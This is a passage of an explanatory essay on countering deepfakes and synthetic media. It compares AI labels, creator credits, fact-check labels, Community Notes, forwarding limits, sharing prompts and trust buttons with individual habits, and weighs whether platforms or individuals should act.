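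The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, so a confident false claim is more credible when it seems to come from one. Accurate explanations tend to need nuance, which readers may prefer to get from a human expert. The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and other research on text conflicts with them. Wittenberg and colleagues cite a study in which an AI label reduced belief in both true and false news headlines.

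The study is a weak guide to synthetic video. Health advice can be correct even if AI wrote it, but labeling a video that seems to show a burning tower as AI-made removes the main reason to believe there was a fire. This may be why AI labels reduced belief in the misleading images that Wittenberg and colleagues tested.

Labels can also affect unlabeled posts, because viewers who come to expect labels on AI content may take an unlabeled picture as genuine. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, found signs of this, according to LeeYouk's summary. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but participants became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labeled AI images.

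The human-made pictures had no label because they needed none. A deepfake whose watermark someone has removed looks the same to a viewer, so it would presumably gain credibility in the same way. Suppose that platforms label a share *ℓ* of fakes, that a label lowers belief in a fake by *a*, and that the absence of a label raises belief in the other fakes by *b*. Labeling reduces belief in fakes overall only if:

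*a* / *b* > (1 − *ℓ*) / *ℓ*

If a third of fakes are labeled, labeling reduces overall trust in fakes only when trust in the labeled ones drops by more than twice as much as trust in the unlabeled ones rises. If 90 percent are labeled, the drop only has to be more than a ninth of the rise. Partial labeling also helps people who deliberately strip the signals, because their fakes gain trust when others label theirs. The calculation leaves out real footage, for which some extra trust would be welcome.

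### Crediting creators

A plain AI label gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. A finance creator interviewed for LeeYouk's November 2026 study described using AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator hadn't disclosed this, considering it a minor adjustment, and worried that a label would make people assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. LeeYouk also cites 13 experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI.

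LeeYouk's alternative works like film credits. Creators mark which parts of a picture AI changed, say how and why, and can attach the source images and prompts. Viewers can blur the generated parts, compare the credits with an automatic detector's result, and check the creator's record of past disclosures. The hope is that a good record becomes valuable enough to give creators a reason to be honest.

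Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried the credits with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Creators used them to explain their choices and admit when they were unsure of a source. Viewers consulted them and reported becoming more aware of partial edits. But viewers who thought well of a disclosure didn't consistently trust what the picture showed. That is sensible, because a creator can be open about using AI and still be wrong about the war.

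The study was small and used hypothetical scenarios. It can't show whether someone spreading a deepfake on purpose would fill in the form honestly, or whether people scrolling a feed would open the credits. LeeYouk does cite research in which detailed disclosures on news stories led more readers to check the sources, a useful habit, but also lowered readers' trust.

### What viewers still have to do

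A label helps only the viewers who notice it. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' larger collection of posts, 40 percent of Instagram's AI labels and 18 percent of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open. Of the 31 synthetic posts in the hand-checked sample that had a visible mark in the picture, 14 had only a small Gemini symbol in a corner. If platforms label a third of deepfakes and a viewer notices half the labels, the viewer sees a warning on one deepfake in six. Even a written disclosure can fail, as with the Gosport protest video, which fact-checkers had to debunk despite the disclosure in its caption.

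Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant a single post, so participants had far more reason to read the label than someone flicking through a hundred clips. Their results are better evidence of how labels affect people who have seen them than of how labels affect people scrolling through a feed.

People also need to know what a mark means. The Sora logo warns only people who have heard of Sora. The chatbot Grok mistook a watermarked clip for a report by "Sora News," an outlet that doesn't exist. Even understanding a label may not be enough to undo a video's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky found that deepfakes still affected viewers who had been told in advance that the video was fake.

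Looking for an AI label takes a second and is worth making a habit if the viewer treats the two results differently. A label is good evidence that AI had a part in the picture, but the viewer still needs to check whether the claim is true. If there is no label, the viewer has learned little and should check other sources if the clip matters.

Someone who has the file can also upload it to the Content Credentials checking site or to Google's and OpenAI's tools, all of which are free. Google's and OpenAI's tools are more likely to work on a clip from social media, because their signals survived posting to the platforms in the September test. Each tool recognizes only the marks it was built to read, so a clip could still come from another generator even if none of the three finds a mark.

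People who film real events can help others, such as a reporter or a court, verify the footage later by keeping the original file. A copy downloaded from a platform will probably have lost any credentials the camera added.

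## What platforms can do that individuals cannot

Platform-level defenses apply to all of a platform's users, so they also reach people who never chose to be careful. Someone who shares startling clips without thinking will still run into a warning label or a forwarding cap. The best independent evidence concerns crowd-written notes on X, which cut reposts by about half once a note is attached. But most notes appear after most of the sharing has happened, and most false posts never get one.

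### Fact-check labels and lower ranking

When an outside organization in Meta's fact-checking program rates a post false, Meta labels the post, shows it to fewer people, and uses software to put the same label on copies. Meta reported labeling 49.34 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025 (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Labeling copies matters because hundreds of pages may post the same fabricated story, and a person who has debunked one copy can do nothing about the rest.

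Experiments on labels conflict. For *This photograph has been altered* (Shen, Kasra and O'Brien, 2021), 2,440 people rated the credibility of doctored news photographs on a five-point scale. A label reading "Altered" lowered the average rating from 3.69 to 2.53, and worked about equally well when people had already seen the photograph without it. This result looks more hopeful than those of experiments in which deepfakes influenced viewers who knew they were fake, but Shen and colleagues asked about the picture's credibility, not about any person or event in it.

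In the main stage of *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023), 10,531 Facebook users said whether they would share true and false posts about COVID-19. Neither fact-check labels on the false posts nor links to related articles measurably changed their answers. A nudge to think about accuracy reduced intended sharing of false posts by 4.9 percent, from about 47 percent of posts to 44 percent.

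Lower ranking doesn't require viewers to notice or believe anything, which is an advantage against a convincing fake. But the literature reviewed by Jahn and colleagues suggests the penalty can wear off. When Facebook reduced the reach of pages that repeatedly posted misinformation, engagement fell in the short term, but the pages could make up for it by posting more and gaining followers. They could also lift the penalty by deleting the flagged posts. Jahn and colleagues complain that platforms disclose too little about such measures for outsiders to study them properly.

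### Crowd-written notes

On X, volunteers propose notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm uses past ratings to estimate which raters tend to disagree, and X displays a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to get a note displayed without the other's support, but it also lets either side block a note by withholding approval. Only about a tenth of proposed notes appear.

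Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a displayed note whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed nearly the same path until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the gap that opened afterward.

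The table divides the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The middle column shows the share of reposts still to come when the note appeared, which is the overall reduction divided by the later reduction.

| Delay before the note | Reduction in later reposts | Share of reposts still to come | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
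| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% (could be chance) | 2% | 0.1% |
| All noted posts | 46.1% | 25% | 11.6% |

Notes reduced views by 13.5 percent after they appeared and 5.5 percent overall, much less than they reduced reposts. One reason is that neither X nor Meta automatically lowers the ranking of a post with a note, as *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out. In the slowest group, views grew faster after the note, perhaps because it drew attention to a stale post.

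Other independent studies of X give similar figures. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimated that notes cut the spread of posts after they appeared by 62 percent, and that they would have cut total reposts by 53 percent if every note had appeared two hours after the post. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) found that notes cut later spread by almost half but overall spread by only 16 to 21 percent. It also found that more people deleted their posts once a note appeared, which the estimate of spread doesn't include.

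*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an analysis that seems to contradict these results. It found no effect of notes on engagement with misinformation, although the same researchers had previously estimated a reduction of about 60 percent. Timing probably explains the difference. If most of a post's spread has already happened, a note can halve the remainder without noticeably changing the total.

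In X's own randomized test before the wider launch, users who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the misleading posts. The test measured individual decisions, so it can't show how far the posts would have spread.

### Notes on AI-generated media

Notes should suit synthetic media in one respect, because whether AI made a video is usually a narrower question than whether a political claim is misleading. In the 2023 data, notes cut later reposts by 45.6 percent on posts with a single video and by 37.9 percent on text-only posts. They worked especially well when the note writer said the media had been altered.

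*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined over 150,000 pairs of notes and posts about misleading images and video on X, up to January 2026. Raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36 percent of the posts with AI-generated video, compared with 30 percent for real video with a false caption. But users took longer to propose a first note on the AI videos (a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1). A slow correction does more harm when a post is spreading widely, and the AI videos were about a quarter more common among the most popular posts than among all posts.

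The dataset includes only posts on which somebody proposed a note, so it leaves out any fake that fooled everyone. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree faster about AI content because it still has recognizable flaws and note writers can cite detection tools. These advantages may not last. On images from X, one specialized detector caught 75 percent of AI-generated pictures from early 2023 but only 39 percent of those from late 2025.

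People who write Community Notes on X also cite chatbots, most often Grok, and they often link to its replies there. Grok cites notes too, as it did during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. If a note relies on Grok and Grok then repeats the note, a reader may mistake them for two independent checks.

Crowds can also be too suspicious. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people vote on whether posts are real or AI-generated. The crowd caught 18 of 21 AI videos but also labeled 8 of 23 real ones as AI. Xue and colleagues' participants, judging individually, caught a smaller share of fakes and had about the same rate of false alarms. X's requirement that people with different viewpoints agree may filter out some of these errors, though political disagreement does not imply independent skill at spotting fakes.

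### Forwarding limits and built-in prompts

WhatsApp lets people forward a message to at most five chats at once, so someone who wants to reach 20 has to forward it four times. The company has also limited messages that have already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, and in April 2020 it announced that forwarding of such messages had fallen by 70 percent. That figure includes both true and false messages, so it doesn't show whether the proportion of false ones fell.

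Jahn and colleagues cite a model in which forwarding caps raise the share of messages that are true, if messages change a little each time someone passes them on. Errors accumulate over long chains of forwarding, and a cap shortens the chains. The model fits retyped rumors better than deepfakes, because a forwarded video shows the same false scene at every step. Against synthetic media, a cap mainly gives people time to check.

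A cap works in encrypted chats, where the platform can't read the messages and so can't label them. It also doesn't require anyone to judge what is true.

Twitter tried two kinds of friction in 2020. The first was a prompt to open an article before retweeting it. The only results are Twitter's own, reported in Neowin's *Twitter's experiment to get more people to read articles before tweeting worked* (2020). People who saw the prompt opened articles 40 percent more often, and opening articles before retweeting them rose by 33 percent. Twitter did not report whether people shared fewer falsehoods. The idea also transfers poorly to video, because someone who has just watched a fake clip has already seen what the prompt would ask them to open.

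On October 20, 2020, shortly before the US election, Twitter changed the retweet button so that it first invited people to add a comment. The company reported that retweets and quote tweets together fell by 20 percent, and it dropped the change that December. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024), an independent study of over 160,000 tweets by US news outlets, found that the change significantly reduced news sharing, more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. Friction applied regardless of content can therefore affect political groups unequally and reduce the sharing of real news.

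The message in an interruption may matter more than the extra click. In a randomized experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared confirmation clicks, fact-checks, requests to consider the content carefully and a message that made people aware of misinformation. The awareness message reduced the sharing of false news most and increased the sharing of true news. Short reminders also helped in the trials of accuracy prompts on Facebook and Twitter, though only a little.

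### Rewarding accuracy

Prompts don't change the reward for sharing, and people like whatever catches their attention. Two of the three psychologists who studied habitual sharing on Facebook tested a different reward, a Trust button beside the Like button. In their simulated feeds, participants gave more trusts to accurate posts than to inaccurate ones, even when the accurate ones clashed with their politics. People who received trusts for what they shared gradually shared more accurate posts and less misinformation. The change was larger after 80 posts than after 16.

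No major platform has adopted the button, so there is no field evidence of its effects. On a real platform, people could trade trusts with friends or buy them from fake accounts.

Convincing fakes pose a more basic problem, because the button can reward accuracy only if viewers recognize it. Suppose that people click Trust on every clip they think is real, and that they judge clips as well as the average participant in Xue and colleagues' study. About 63% of viewers would trust a real clip and 39% a synthetic one. The real clip would get more trusts if both had the same audience, but a fake with 1.7 times as many viewers would overtake it. A platform would have to show trusts as a share of viewers to correct for this, and even then the fake would appear with endorsements from 39% of its viewers.

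### Where these measures stand in late 2026

Meta ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes. On September 9, 2026, it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, a step toward replacing fact-checkers there too, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Fact-checking continues in those countries during the test, and the public can't yet see the notes.

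Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected the next day. The board argued that Community Notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking, partly because they often rely on fact-checks (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Meta has given no date for the change and, according to Mündges, has not said what result would lead it to keep the fact-checkers.

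Meta reports 1.4 million contributors in the United States, more than 50,000 notes published in about a year and a half, and over 200 million people who saw a note in July 2026. Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.34 million labels in the EU. The comparison exaggerates the gap in human effort, since most of those labels probably went to copies that software had matched. But viewers see copies too, and each copy on Meta's platforms needs its own note.

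The company also says it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as it labeled under the old US program. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, tested whether the notes appear on the same kind of posts as the old labels. Of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025, only 3.0 percent carried a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta replied that its program is younger than X's and needs time. AFP has a stake in the argument because it takes part in Meta's fact-checking program outside the US, but anyone can check whether a post has a note.

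On X, software is replacing the volunteers who write notes. Mündges cites a count in which eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. This could shorten the delay, the system's greatest weakness, though people still have to rate the notes.

Professional fact-checkers, whose work both systems use, are also under pressure. At their annual conference in June 2026, they discussed financial trouble and obstruction by governments (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

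### Coverage, effect and timing

A simple product makes it possible to compare a platform measure with a habit:

exposures prevented = share covered × effect where applied × share of spread still to come

The first factor is the share of fakes that a platform measure reaches, or the share of people who have the habit. The table compares platform notes with the habit of thinking about accuracy before sharing.

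| | Notes on X | Notes on Instagram | Accuracy habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share covered | 20.5% of fakes | 3.0% of fakes | 10% of users |
| Effect where applied | 13.5% fewer later views | 13.5% fewer later views | 4.9% less sharing |
| Share of spread still to come | 41% | 41% | 100% |
| Exposures prevented | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

For notes, the calculation assumes that fakes get notes as often as the posts AFP debunked, and that the effects measured on X in 2023 still hold and apply to Instagram. The 41 percent is the overall reduction in views divided by the later reduction. For the habit, the 10 percent is invented. The 4.9 percent is the effect of the nudge in Kenya and Nigeria, a generous figure for the habit because those users had a reminder and reported only what they intended to do. The last factor is 100 percent because the habit works from the first share. The table also assumes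 that every exposure comes from sharing.

The figure for the habit leaves out the further shares that each prevented share would have led to, while the measured effect of notes already includes them. If each viewer of a fake brings in 0.9 more on average, a 0.5 percent drop in sharing reduces the fake's reach by about 4 percent, which is more than notes do. If an algorithm supplies most of the viewers, the habit prevents less than 0.5 percent of the exposure. The table therefore shows that both now prevent a small part of the exposure, but not which is better.

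Platforms and individuals differ much more in how far they could improve. Suppose a platform covered 80 percent of fakes by matching copies, acted while half of the views were still to come, and lowered the fakes' ranking enough to halve those remaining views. It would prevent 20 percent of all exposures. If every user adopted the accuracy habit, the equivalent figure would be only 4.9 percent before counting knock-on shares, and convincing synthetic media would reduce it further. Lowering a fake's ranking works however realistic the fake is, provided that somebody has identified it.

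The product is a count of exposures, so it doesn't measure what happens to people who have already seen the clip. On average, 59 percent of a noted post's views came before the note, when viewers had only their own habits to rely on.

### The defenses side by side

| Defense | Who acts | When | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about accuracy | Viewer | Before sharing | Having some reason for doubt | The fake convinces, or is too funny to matter |
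| Pausing | Viewer | Before sharing | A cue, and a good use of the time | The viewer already believes the clip |
| Lateral reading | Viewer | After seeing the post | Reliable pages about the source or claim | Data voids, new accounts |
| Checking the image or event | Viewer | Hours or days later | Other footage, news coverage or a fact-check | First hours, minor events |
| Calling back | Person who gets the call | Before paying | A number they already had | Pressure to stay on the line |
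| Seeing less | Viewer | Before exposure | Knowing which sources to drop | New accounts, missed real news |
| Provenance and AI labels | AI companies, camera makers, platforms | When someone makes and posts the file | Signals that survive copying | Missing signals, unnoticed labels |
| Fact-check labels and lower ranking | Fact-checkers and platform | After a fact-check | Funding and the platform's consent | Unchecked fakes, canceled programs |
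| Crowd-written notes | Contributors and platform | Often a day later | Agreement between opposing raters | Late notes, or none |
| Forwarding limits | Platform | At each forward | Spread from chat to chat | True messages slow down too |
| Built-in prompts | Platform | At the share button | People reading them | People click through |
| Trust buttons | Platform and users | After posting | Viewers recognizing what is accurate | Convincing fakes earn trust |

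### Who should act

The behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that researchers have put too much effort into changing individual behavior and too little into changing the systems in which people act. In their view, the individual approach has small effects and draws attention and support away from regulation. Companies have a motive to encourage it, because they can leave a problem alone if consumers are expected to solve it. For synthetic media, the worry is that campaigns telling people to pause and check make it easier for platforms to keep recommending fakes.

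Defenders of individual habits reply that these habits work in private messages, where platforms can't see what people send, and don't need a platform's cooperation. They also argue that habits carry less risk of censorship, because readers decide for themselves what to believe.

The first reply is only partly right, since forwarding limits also work in private messages. The second has become stronger since 2025, when Meta ended professional fact-checking for its American users. Anyone who had learned lateral reading could still use it.

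The censorship objection is stronger against some measures than others. Lower ranking lets a company reduce a post's audience because someone has judged it false, and a government could pressure the company to misuse that power. A note adds information without changing the post's ranking, and a forwarding cap applies regardless of content. Critics often ignore these differences. Molloy (2026), in *Ten Years After "Post-Truth," Fact-Checking Is "Censorship"*, argues that the people being fact-checked settled on the word "censorship" because it worked. Leaving the matter to individuals isn't neutral, because ranking algorithms already determine which clips people see.

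The best-known evidence that individual remedies can crowd out systemic ones comes from climate policy. In experiments that David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published in 2019, people were less supportive of a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge that made green electricity the default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve. This suggests that support fell because people expected too much of the nudge, and that an honest estimate of its effect might prevent the drop.

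It is uncertain whether the same happens with misinformation. A carbon tax costs voters money, which gives them a reason to favor an easier option, while a rule requiring platforms to act on fakes costs most users little. Meta's retreat doesn't look like crowding out either. Mantzarlis attributes it to a wish to please the Trump administration, and Meta replaced what it dropped with another platform-level measure, not advice to users.

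The two approaches also depend on each other. Before X can display a note, somebody has to notice a doubtful clip, look for the original and write down what they found. Lateral reading lessons teach these habits. The platform can then show one careful person's work to millions of people who would never have checked.

A survey experiment could test for crowding out directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read media literacy tips, the same tips with an estimate of how little they achieve alone, or an unrelated text, and then ask how strongly they support specific duties for platforms. If the climate result also applies here, support would fall only in the group that read the tips without the estimate.
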